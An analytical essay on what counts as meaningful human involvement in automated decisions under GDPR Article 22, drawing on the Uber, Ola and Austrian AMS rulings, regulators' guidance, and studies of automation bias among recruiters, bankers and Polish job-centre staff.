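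Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one ground for deactivation. It leaves out the fraud suspensions, which may have been far more numerous. The AP has not published a total. The number of drivers is relevant to the size of the fine but not to whether Uber broke the rule, because Article 22 protects each person separately. The figure also does not show who made the decisions. If Uber's staff made those 126 decisions, the company should be able to produce records of who opened each file and when.

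The AP also found Uber in breach for not sufficiently informing drivers that it was making automated decisions about them. PPC Land interprets this to mean that a notice of deactivation does not satisfy the duty to inform. This second breach also made the first harder for drivers to discover.

Under the GDPR, a fine for such breaches can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the maximum roughly €1.78 billion and the actual fine about 46% of that. The AP's published summary does not divide the fine between the two breaches, so it is unclear how much of it was for the lack of human involvement.

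Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land, and is still contesting two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024. The findings about permanent deactivation could change because the parties disagree about the facts. The finding about suspensions looks more secure. In the replies Reuters reported, Uber said its fraud suspensions were usually brief but did not claim that a person had approved each one beforehand.

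### When the company can point to its staff

The older Amsterdam cases are more useful for an employer with recruiters, because there Uber said that people had decided. The App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British trade union, brought a challenge in October 2020. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the District Court heard claims by three drivers from the UK and one from Lisbon, whom Uber had removed for reasons that included irregular trips it associated with fraud. (The reinstatement in the title came from a default judgment. Uber had put forward no defence in that case, so it is no guide to how much human involvement is enough.)

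In the contested case, Uber said its software flagged possible fraud and blocked the driver's account. It said a specialist risk team then investigated, and two of the team's members had to agree before Uber deactivated the driver permanently. In March 2021 the District Court accepted this as human involvement and held that the permanent deactivations were not solely automated.

On paper, this procedure gave the staff the power to change the outcome. They acted before the permanent decision took effect, they could refuse to confirm the fraud signal, and one dissenting employee could prevent an immediate deactivation. The drivers' evidence did not persuade the judges that the team worked differently in practice.

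The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on 4 April 2023. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" because, on the facts, the reviews were only a symbolic act. The review team worked from Kraków. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the team's members had, and it had not given the drivers a hearing before removing them.

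Both courts considered the same review procedure, but they differed on how much Uber had to prove about it. The District Court accepted an account of the steps employees were supposed to follow, whereas the Court of Appeal wanted to know what employees had contributed in these drivers' cases. The second approach is fairer, since only the company knows what happened inside the risk team. The Court of Appeal also refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions, which would have left drivers having to disprove a review they could not see.

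The court ruled the same day in a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' pay for rides it treated as invalid. In 2021, the District Court had found that no human appeared to take part before such a deduction, and that the deduction was therefore a solely automated decision. On appeal, Ola also had to explain how it used scores that estimated how likely a driver was to be committing fraud.

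Ola's deductions resemble the suspensions that led to the 2026 fine, because in both cases no human was involved whose powers a court could examine. Uber's permanent deactivations, as the Court of Appeal saw them, are closer to the case of the applicant who scored 54, because someone handled the file and the company had to show that this affected the outcome.

### Departing from the output without permission or penalty

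Uber's rule that two employees must agree favoured the drivers, at least on paper, because it made the harmful outcome harder to reach. The same kind of rule can also make a favourable outcome harder to reach. Suppose a recruiter can confirm "reject" alone but needs a manager's signature to change it to "invite". The employer could describe the signature as an extra human check, but it limits the recruiter's power to overrule the software. One way to examine a procedure is to count the steps needed to follow the output and the steps needed to depart from it, separately for favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

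If a recruiter must ask a manager for permission to change the outcome, the decision is not necessarily solely automated, because the manager may be the decision-maker. A manager who reads the application and is free to agree with the recruiter has the power to change the outcome, but only in the files that a recruiter sends up. If the recruiter never asks, nobody with that power has looked at the applicant's file. If the manager refuses every request as a matter of policy, nobody has that power.

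Penalties for overriding the software are harder to find, because employers seldom write them down. A recruiter's annual appraisal might include how often her choices match the software's, or how many of the people she invited against its advice left within six months. If nobody measures how the software's recommended candidates turned out, a cautious recruiter will learn to follow its advice. She still has the formal authority to overrule it, but the Working Party's guidelines do not address what happens to someone who uses that authority.

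A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive (2024), covers companies that organise work through apps. Article 10 requires that the people who oversee automated decisions have the authority to override them, and protects these people from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job. It also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a platform cannot automate even a short suspension, whether or not it would count as significant under Article 22 of the GDPR.

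Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It will not help the recruiters in the example unless their employer is a platform, but other employers could adopt the same protection in their internal rules. A regulator might reasonably ask an employer why it had not done so.

### When the organisation's own policy decides

A recruiter may have a working "invite" button, need nobody's permission and face no penalty, but still have no choice about candidates who score below 60 because her employer's policy is to refuse them all an interview. The bank in the SCHUFA case may have had a similar policy, although the CJEU did not examine why it refused almost everyone with a low score.

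Not every policy that restricts a human has this result. If the employer requires a driving licence and the recruiter checks the application for one, she applies a strict rule but establishes the fact herself. If the policy refers to the score, she has nothing left to establish. An auditor should therefore search hiring policies, training slides and instructions to managers for references to the score, the label or a colour code.

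A decision made by employees can still be unfair if they rely too heavily on an automated score, as an Australian case shows. Australia is outside the GDPR, but since 2024 its law has protected platform workers from unfair deactivation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* reports that the country's workplace tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider because its employees had focused on his automated customer rating, which had fallen below 85%, and had not considered his side. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary". Under Article 22, the further question would be whether the employees were free to keep a rider whose rating was below 85%.

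The most thorough litigation about people who formally decide comes from Austria. The public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as age, sex, education and previous employment. It sorted them into three groups:

- people with high chances, for whom the model gave a probability above 66% of at least three months' work within the next seven months
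- people with low chances, for whom it gave a probability below 25% of at least six months' work within two years
- everyone else, in a middle group

A jobseeker's group influenced what support they were likely to receive, and the AMS intended to concentrate its more expensive programmes on the middle group. A counsellor discussed the result with the jobseeker and made the final decision on the classification.

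In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the system from the start of 2021. It found the legal basis insufficient and was not convinced that the counsellors' formal role would stop them from simply adopting the result. The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the prohibition. It held that Article 22 did not apply, because the counsellor made the final decision and the system's estimate was only one source of information for that decision. The AMS had also planned instructions and training to stop counsellors from accepting the estimate without thought.

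This court also found human involvement sufficient, for reasons similar to those of the Amsterdam District Court. Both courts relied on the power the organisation had given its staff and on internal rules for using it. This was perhaps more understandable for the AMS, because the system had not yet gone into regular use nationwide and there was little practice to examine.

The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the CJEU's judgment on SCHUFA. Applying the CJEU's reasoning, it held that the estimate itself could be an automated decision if it was decisive for the group a jobseeker was placed in. The lower court had not established whether the estimate was decisive, so the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back.

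The Dutch and Austrian judgments both concerned what proof is needed, and in each country a higher court overturned the finding of sufficient human involvement. None of these courts suggested that formal power to change the outcome is irrelevant. Without it, Uber and the AMS would have had no argument. But an employer that can show only a job description and a training plan would be relying on the kind of evidence that succeeded in 2020 and 2021 but failed in 2023.

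The employer would have a stronger case if it could show individual decisions, such as a rejected label with the recruiter's reasons next to it. Uber apparently had no record of this kind that satisfied the Court of Appeal. The AMS could hardly have had many before its system was in regular use, and an employer about to introduce scoring software has the same problem. It can describe what its recruiters will be allowed to do and may have results from a trial run, but it cannot yet show how they will behave under ordinary conditions.

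### Undoing effects that have already occurred

When a human reviews a decision only after it has taken effect, her influence depends on what she can still put right. A mistaken deduction from a driver's pay is easy to reverse, because the company can return the money. A suspension is harder to reverse, because restoring the account does not give the driver back the fares lost in the meantime. The employee reviewing the suspension also needs the authority to compensate the driver.

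An applicant's chance of having a refusal reversed disappears quickly. Suppose the software sends a refusal on Monday and a recruiter notices on Thursday that it overlooked two years of relevant work. If the employer has already filled every interview slot, the recruiter may be able to change the applicant's status from "reject" to "invite" but have no interview to offer. She can change the outcome only if the employer keeps some slots open or lets her add one. That depends on who controls the interview calendar and the budget, which the software's permission settings don't show.

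Undoing the effect of an unlawful automated decision does not make the decision lawful, but it can still matter legally. If a company blocks a driver and lifts the block within minutes, before she loses anything, the effect was perhaps never significant. If it lifts the block after three weeks, she may claim compensation for her loss.

The founder of PersonalData.IO told Reuters that the group is preparing a class action for drivers. A foundation's collective claim, in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, covers more than deactivation. It alleges that Uber systematically subjects drivers to automated decisions based on intrusive and opaque profiling, and that drivers cannot tell how their behaviour affects their pay or the rides they are offered. If a court accepts these allegations, it will be harder to say what undoing the decision would mean,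 because there would be thousands of small allocations over several years and no single refusal to reverse.

### What regulators will examine next

Automated decision-making in recruitment is reportedly the topic of the 2027 joint action by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018, brings together the national authorities and chooses a topic for joint action each year.

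The Board set up the procedure in 2020. As the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework* explains in connection with the 2026 topic, national authorities join voluntarily and carry out their own actions. The Board then combines and analyses the results, and authorities may follow up at national or European level. An applicant whose national authority does not take part would gain little directly, although the joint report could still influence how that authority interprets Article 22.

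The formal questions will probably be the easiest for employers to answer in such an exercise. Within a few days, they can send the regulator a process diagram, the recruiters' permissions and the policy on scores. From these documents, the regulator can identify an employer like the one that refused 7,000 people before any recruiter saw their files. The documents are much less useful for assessing how the other 3,000 applicants were treated, because their recruiters may have had all the power they needed but only a few seconds to use it.

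## Giving the human what independent judgment requires

Even if the recruiters have full formal power over the 3,000 labelled applications, they may still approve almost every label because they see little besides the score or have no time to read anything else. To overrule a label for good reasons, they also need information, discretion, skill, time, a usable interface and managers who back them.

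### What the regulators ask for

The most detailed guidance comes from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch regulator that fined Uber. The AP consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July. The guidance has four parts: the human, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the final version as practical help for organisations.

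The AP soon relied on the guidance in supervising the Dutch tax authority. On 8 August 2025 it wrote to the tax authority about more than 100 tools that select tax returns and taxpayers for closer checks. The tax authority had reported that a human took part in the process for over three quarters of these tools. In the annexes to its letter, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the AP told the tax authority to find out whether this involvement was meaningful, meaning that a human's assessment, not the computer's, determines the consequences. Employees must have all the relevant data, be able to consider individual circumstances, understand at least in outline how the tool reaches its result, and be willing to go against it. The AP added that time pressure or an unclear system can make a decision "solely automated" even if a human takes part.

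The British and Spanish regulators make many of the same points. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft, updated on 31 March 2026 after a change in UK law. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*, and another law firm's note, Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version later in the year. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The Spanish note is much shorter than the Dutch guidance but more specific about time.

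Several respondents to the Dutch consultation asked what a "decision" is, when it "significantly" affects someone and what legal status the guidance would have, according to the AP's summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The AP left the first two questions out of the final guidance and promised separate work on key concepts, including significant effects. An employer can therefore use the guidance to improve its recruiters' work, but not to find out whether Article 22 applies.

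Sterz and colleagues proposed a more general test in 2024, under which a person oversees a machine effectively only if she has causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power is close to formal influence. The other conditions help to distinguish failures that look the same in a log. Three recruiters might each approve every label they see, one because she cannot open the applications, another because she is too tired to read them, and a third because she only wants to clear the queue. Access to the applications would help only the first.

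### Information beyond what the software used

In its draft, the AP gives an example of software that marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in later than his colleagues. A human assessor might quickly notice that he had a dentist's appointment that day, but only if someone had given her access to a calendar or to the employee's message. If she saw only the clock-in times, she would probably agree with the software.

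A recruiter therefore needs the whole application, including attachments the software could not read, and a list of what the software took into account. She also needs a way to ask the applicant questions. The AP mentions address fields that are empty because the person has a protected address, and amounts that look like fraud because of a misplaced comma. A human can often recognise such cases from the file, but sometimes only the person concerned can explain them.

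The reviewer also needs context for the score. The AP points out that a risk score of 0.5 means little to someone who does not know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. Likewise, the recruiter cannot tell from the applicant's 54 whether she lost points for a gap in her CV or for a missing keyword, or whether people with 54 points do worse in the job than people with 60. The AEPD expects more than the AP and wants the reviewer to be able to know how the organisation collected the input data, what data are implicit in the model and what context the system left out. Few recruiters could find this out for themselves, so the employer would have to get it from the supplier and explain it in a page or two of plain language.

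The AP warns that too much data can overwhelm an assessor, and that asking for more can itself burden the person asked. A recruiter who asks about a two-year gap in a CV may learn of an illness she did not need to know about. She could instead ask whether the applicant has any relevant experience that the CV does not show.

Missing information is fairly easy to detect. An auditor can pick a few rejected applicants and ask the recruiter for one fact about each that does not appear on the score screen. If she cannot give one, or if her written reasons only repeat the software's summary, she probably had no other information. Respondents to the Dutch consultation described a related problem, which psychologists call "what you see is all there is". People draw conclusions from the information they can see and forget that some may be missing. A recruiter may therefore believe she has enough information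 when she does not.

### Discretion to weigh it

The AP calls the human contribution "menselijk inzicht", or human insight, which its English draft translates as "discretion". It admits that this is perhaps the hardest part to define. In its example, software rates an applicant's cover letter a 9 for leadership, based on her writing style. After an interview, an experienced assessor thinks she lacks leadership qualities, but the 9 makes him doubt himself, because he finds his judgment harder to explain than a number.

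The assessor arguably has the better evidence, since he has spoken to the applicant and the software has only analysed her prose. The software's score of 9 is precise but not necessarily accurate. The employer could help him by accepting observations as reasons, such as that the applicant could not describe any occasion when she had led anyone. The employer should also not demand a better reason for departing from a score than for following it.

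In this example, the human's judgment counts against the applicant. Discretion can do harm, and the AP acknowledges that people have biases an algorithm may lack. Some respondents thought organisations should consider to what extent assessors must be able to justify their decisions. A short written reason seems a sensible minimum, because a colleague can then see whether "not a leader" is based on the interview or on the applicant's accent.

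An assessor may also have discretion but use it for the wrong purpose. The AP describes an intermediary that handles claims for insurers and instructs its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. These assessors lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. A quota can have a similar effect in recruitment. If each of four recruiters handles 750 files and may invite exactly 125 people, the recruiter with the strongest batch must reject applicants whom a colleague would have invited. The employer could avoid this by letting the recruiters compare borderline cases before they fill the last places.

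The AEPD has no separate criterion for discretion but asks about pressure on the reviewer, including pressure from an organisation that has invested in a system and would rather not question it. It also mentions limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute. The Dutch AP's approach is more useful for designing the work, because a recruiter under no pressure may still have a form with two buttons and no space for a reason. The AP notes that an assessor who faces such a yes-or-no choice might have found a tailored solution before the software was introduced.

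### Competence and training

A recruiter must be able to judge applications for this kind of work and know enough about the software to judge its output. The AP asks whether assessors could make the decision without the algorithm, which is a good first test. A newly hired assistant who has only worked with the labels would probably fail it.

The regulators differ on how well the reviewer must understand the software. The AP accepts a general understanding of how it reaches its results. The ICO's draft seems stricter. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the ICO expects reviewers to have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The AEPD emphasises knowledge of the field. In its example, a health professional must specialise in the relevant area to dispute an automated diagnosis.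 Read strictly, the ICO's wording might exclude most recruiters who work with a complex model. For such cases, the AP suggests a team in which people who know the subject work with colleagues who know the algorithm.

Some respondents in the Netherlands went further and argued that meaningful involvement is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm or its data. Others replied, in effect, that techniques for explaining such outputs exist. The first argument is strong if the recruiter has to check the score, since she cannot check a calculation that nobody can describe. It is weaker if she has to judge the application, which she can do without the score, but then she does all the work herself and the employer saves little time.

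Lazcoz and de Hert, researchers whom the AP cites several times, connect human control to explanation in a similar way. Their *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2023) concerns what an organisation must have in place before it can rely on a human without abdicating responsibility. The AP takes two preconditions from it: a data protection impact assessment, which they, like the Working Party, read Article 35 as requiring, and the ability to explain the processing. They refer to a 2018 decision in which France's Constitutional Council treated human intervention as a safeguard and linked it to explaining to people, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing took place. If nobody at the employer can tell the applicant why she scored 54, the recruiter cannot defend or correct the score either. Lazcoz and de Hert also concede that "meaningful" is hard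 to define exactly and that court precedents are scarce.

The AP's draft suggests teaching assessors how the output changes when an input changes, which groups the algorithm flags more often, and how often it makes mistakes. The trainer should not present the algorithm as infallible. The recruiters, for example, could spend an afternoon with twenty old applications, some of which the software scored badly. They could add a year of experience to one, see how far the score moves, and learn that the software ignores jobs with unusual titles.

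Training can also become obsolete when an update changes a system's logic. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, makes this point in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) and recommends periodically testing staff without the system's support. If a recruiter's decisions become slower and more erratic without the system's labels, she has probably come to depend on them. The checklist is a self-assessment tool and does not bind private employers, but it is more specific than the national guidance on several points, including workload.

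### Time for each file

Four recruiters who each work five eight-hour days have 160 hours, or 9,600 minutes. To get through 3,000 files, each recruiter must finish 150 a day, spending an average of 3.2 minutes on each. This assumes that nobody takes a break, attends a meeting or telephones an applicant. The table shows what happens under more realistic assumptions.

| Arrangement for four recruiters | Minutes available | Minutes per file |
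|---|---|---|
| Five days, eight hours a day on files | 9,600 | 3.2 |
| Five days, six hours a day on files | 7,200 | 2.4 |
| The same, with 150 ten-minute phone calls | 5,700 | 1.9 |
| Fifteen days, six hours a day, no calls | 21,600 | 7.2 |

In 3.2 minutes, a recruiter can apply a few simple requirements and check whether the software missed something specific, such as a driving licence, a language or two years of work under an unusual job title. But if the CV, cover letter and answers come to 900 words and she reads 240 words a minute, reading them once takes 3.75 minutes. She would have no time left to think about an unconventional career, or about the quality of the writing in a cover letter, which the AP names as a factor that generally needs a human. A ten-minute phone call would take up the time allotted to three other applicants.

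Whether 3.2 minutes is enough depends on what the employer says its recruiters do. It may be enough for a one-page form and four clear requirements, but not if the employer claims that recruiters weigh each applicant's whole background. The AP declines to set a standard because there is "no ideal time unit", though it accepts that a decision with smaller consequences may need less time. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day. Over an eight-hour day, this means reading and analysing about 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD calls generally not feasible. This example is too extreme to help with the recruiters' case.

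The employer can measure how long reviews take before it starts. The AP advises going through the process several times with the assessors, with synthetic data if necessary. If a careful review takes seven minutes, the same four recruiters need about three weeks, and the employer must either accept the delay or hire more people. If it still plans for one week, it knows in advance that most applicants will not get a careful review.

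The recruiters could also divide their time unevenly. If they spend a minute and a half on each of 2,000 straightforward files, they have 6.6 minutes for each of the other 1,000. This is reasonable if the recruiters pick out the difficult files themselves after a first look. If the software picks them by score, candidates with low scores get less time, much like those marked red in the ICO's case study.

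The AP asks organisations whether assessors must complete a minimum number of decisions a day, since such a target encourages speed. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift. It also recommends that staff have no other tasks while they review and take "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. An employer that gives four people a five-day week to review 3,000 files has in effect set a minimum of 150 files a day for each person.

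Lack of time is usually visible in how recruiters work. They open files seconds apart, leave attachments unread and approve many labels just before the deadline.

### The score first, last or not at all

People tend to hold on to the first piece of information they receive, which is known as anchoring. The AP warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" will influence how an assessor sees everything else. When the recruiter first opened the applicant's file, "reject" was already filled in. If she read the application at all, she was looking for a reason to change that result. Experiments have tested how strongly people follow machine advice, but regardless of their findings, an employer has to choose the order in which its screen shows the recommendation and the application.

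Showing the score first saves time and can direct the recruiter to something worth checking. With 3.2 minutes per file, she may need that help. But she may also read no further, especially if the score is red. The AP recommends neutral presentation because a red signal can wrongly suggest that someone has committed fraud. The EDPS recommends displaying a confidence score, which expresses how certain the output is. A low value could prompt the recruiter to look more closely, but "95% certain" beside "reject" might persuade her not to check the file.

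If the score comes last, the recruiter records her own provisional choice before comparing it with the label. The AP describes a variant of this, which it calls "cognitive forcing", as a way to test whether assessors have enough room for their own judgment. Working in this order takes more time. If the first judgment takes 2.8 minutes, the four recruiters have 1,200 minutes left in the week, enough to spend two more minutes on each of 600 disagreements. A recruiter may still change her choice to match the software, so the employer should keep both entries, the first as evidence of what she thought before she saw the score.

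Hiding the score altogether gives the recruiter the most independence from it. But she can no longer notice when the software has misread a date, and the employer may see little reason to pay for the scores. A hidden score also still has influence if it enters an average or determines which files she receives. For instance, she knows that everyone she sees scored at least 50.

Another possibility is to show the software's findings without the number or the label. A recruiter can check "No customer service experience found" against the CV in a few seconds, but cannot do that with "54". The AP suggests something similar for risk scores, with separate entries such as "risk of theft" and "risk of vandalism" in place of a general score. Some respondents also thought that an algorithm should not give the assessor a finished decision. Showing only the findings is probably the best compromise for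 recruiters with little time, although the choice of findings will still steer their attention. Where the employer can allow more time, showing the score last gives better evidence of independent judgment.

The AP also suggests varying the presentation to keep reviewers from falling into a routine, but warns that this could change the decision and that people must be treated equally. Among applicants for the same ten jobs, one might lose an interview only because her recruiter saw a number and another applicant's recruiter did not. The employer can avoid this by testing different screens on old applications.

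The order of the files also matters. The AP gives the example of a list sorted by place name, which might make someone from Amsterdam more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. Sorting from the highest score to the lowest puts the weakest-looking applicants at the end of the day, when recruiters are tired. Random order avoids this and costs nothing. Respondents also asked for a way to correct or delete wrong data on the screen. Without one, a recruiter who sees that the software has mixed up two employers can reject its conclusion but cannot fix the error, which may then affect the applicant's next application.

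### Support from superiors

The AP describes a manager who receives an automatic e-mail saying that an employee is underperforming. She sees at once that the software has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has told her how to change anything in the system. She has the information and judgment she needs, and lacks only a short instruction.

Instructions can also discourage people from overriding an algorithm. When Polish employment offices introduced a profiling algorithm, staff received a handbook saying that the system recorded every change. According to research that the AP cites, a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff seldom went against the algorithm.

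An employer needs records to prove that its recruiters had real influence. The EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override, and some respondents to the AP wanted assessors to be able to register their disagreement. But if the employer asks for reasons only when a recruiter departs from the label, agreeing becomes the safe choice. It could instead ask for a few words in both cases, or ask for reasons in a random sample of files, whether or not the recruiter agreed. Managers should also explain what they will use the records for. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports that the ICO said reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

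Recruiters also need someone to consult when they are unsure. The AP mentions colleagues and a confidential adviser, and one respondent recommended a written procedure for doubts about the algorithm. For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the EDPS wants more than one person to review the case independently. But if two recruiters read all 3,000 files, the time for each reading falls from 3.2 to 1.6 minutes. It would probably be better to have a second recruiter read only the disputed cases.

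An organisation can undermine its support for the recruiter by letting her take the blame for everything. In its published response to the consultation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) wrote that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". Other respondents worried about accountability, warning that errors often result from the organisation's wider choices and that an assessor's presence can make a system look legitimate while nobody answers for it. These views are compatible if the recruiter answers for how she read a file and the managers answer for the deadline, the software and the number of staff. Respondents therefore wanted training for managers too.

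If recruiters keep correcting the same mistake, the employer should have the software changed. The EDPS writes that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has design flaws, and that an institution should deal with the risks before putting it into production. The EDPS also wants staff to be able to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systematic fault. A recruiter who discovers that the software ignores part-time work could then protect her colleagues' applicants as well as her own.

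An employer that rents its software may not be able to change it. Respondents asked whether organisations can impose requirements on outside developers or must accept design choices that limit what their assessors can do. The employer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so that is the time to ask whether it can hide the label, correct the extracted data and export a record of when each recruiter opened each file.

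## What studies show about people who review machine outputs

A recruiter who has the authority, information and time to reject a software recommendation may still approve whatever the software recommends. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. Another recruiter may disregard recommendations that would have improved her decisions, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. The research gives no simple answer about which of the two an applicant should expect from a reviewer.

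*Automation Bias in the AI Act* traces automation bias to technical, psychological, social and normative factors that can interact. Experiments are good at isolating the psychological factors, but researchers have to observe people at work to see how managers, deadlines and record-keeping affect reviewers.

### Recruiters and bankers with an AI adviser

The experiment closest to the recruitment example comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half of them in human resources (HR) and half in banking.

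The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. In February 2023 they had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. The same people also played a trust game, in which they received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300 and returned as much as they liked. That summer, each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. HR professionals earned more if the person they "hired" had solved more sums, and bankers earned what their borrower had paid back.

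*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes the advice in more detail. The researchers trained "generic" models on the applicants' age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and "fair" models on the same characteristics except gender and nationality. Of the professionals, 477 saw advice from a generic model, 474 saw advice from a fair one and 460 saw no advice. The screen showed the advice as grades, one for each characteristic and one overall. The researchers told people in the generic group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

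The professionals did not follow the advice much. Even when the overall grades differed widely, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The table compares the average performance of the applicants they chose with that of the applicants the models recommended.

| Applicant | Points repaid to bankers | Sums solved for HR professionals |
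|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI advice | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with generic advice | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the generic model | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Chosen with fair advice | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the fair model | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than random selection, and advice did not significantly improve their choices. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

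There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The models had learned from the same 528 applicants, and the researchers did not test them on a separate group, so the advice may have been better than it would be for new applicants. The researchers had also deliberately given the models only the characteristics that appeared on the professionals' screens. The professionals could not read a cover letter or telephone anyone, as a recruiter might, so they could hardly be expected to correct the models' advice.

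### Ignoring the advice but absorbing its bias

Although the professionals often disregarded the advice, it changed whom they favoured. Without AI, they tended to prefer women and Germans. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the professionals who saw their grades discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair models, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias did not. However, a further analysis by Gaudeul and colleagues found that the gender grades themselves had only a marginal influence, which weakens the evidence for the shift on gender. The nationality grades clearly pushed choices towards Germans.

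A small influence on each choice is enough to produce such a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that recruiters choosing between one man and one woman pick the woman 52% of the time without a software score and 48% of the time with one. Over 1,000 pairs, women lose 40 places. No single decision looks as if the recruiter obeyed the software, and a recruiter who often disagrees with it would sincerely deny that it influences her.

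The researchers had told the professionals what was in the generic advice. The professionals still followed it about as often as the fair advice and rated it as no less fair, so a warning on the screen is a weak safeguard.

People who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality also tended to choose accordingly, to about the same degree with AI advice as without it. This eases the worry that unbiased advice might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, but it also means that a fair model did not stop them from acting on their preferences.

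The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override the software, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the software's, had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. An employer could fairly cheaply tell them how the people it hired performed, but it seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

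For Article 22, the experiment mainly shows that a human decision is not necessarily a good one. The professionals could choose whomever they liked, and they went against the strongest advice about 45% of the time. Their choices were no more accurate than chance, and some of their departures from the advice followed their own prejudices. A regulator who saw only the 45% figure might still conclude that they were exercising independent judgment. The GDPR does not require the human to be more accurate than the machine, so an applicant may get a legally human decision that is no better than the machine's.

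The experiment is weaker evidence of how recruiters behave after six months of reviewing files. Nobody lost a job, no manager set a deadline, and each participant made only twelve choices. Participants had two empty boxes to tick, whereas the recruiter in the example finds "reject" already filled in and has to undo it. A pre-filled answer, 150 files a day and wanting to finish work all make agreement more likely. The 55% is therefore probably a poor estimate of how often she would approve the label.

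### Advice that confirms a suspicion

A person may follow a machine only when it agrees with her, rather than holding the general attitude to machines that automation bias or algorithm aversion describes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) examined both this *selective adherence* and automation bias in experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. People did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Members of the public were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype. The researchers did not find this pattern among civil servants, whom they tested shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory use of an algorithm.

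Gaudeul and colleagues read that paper and several others as pointing to selective reliance on AI. In one of these, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that street-level bureaucrats trust AI recommendations "if they confirm their professional judgment", in the words of the title. The JRC team likewise reports that its participants followed the generic advice more often when it matched their own preferences.

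When an applicant has a gap in her CV, a recruiter who already distrusts such gaps will accept "reject" without much thought and may examine "invite" with suspicion. The recruiter's record will contain some disagreements with the software, so the recruiter will look more independent than a colleague who approves every label, even though the disagreements may all go against the same kind of applicant.

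### Polish job centres

Much more evidence, from real decisions, comes from the Polish job centres where a trainer warned staff not to correct profiles. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, according to GISWatch. The category, or "profile of assistance", determined which kinds of help a person could apply for.

The system that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* used 24 questions. The software filled in eight of the answers from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex and length of unemployment. A counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked the answer that fitted best. The software then calculated two values, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", and assigned a profile.

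People given the third profile could not get any of the regular programmes, and job centres hardly ever ran the special ones intended for them, so most received no support. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, puts 33% of unemployed people in this group, 65% in the second and 2% in the first. There was no procedure for appealing against a profile, so the counsellor was the main protection against a wrong result.

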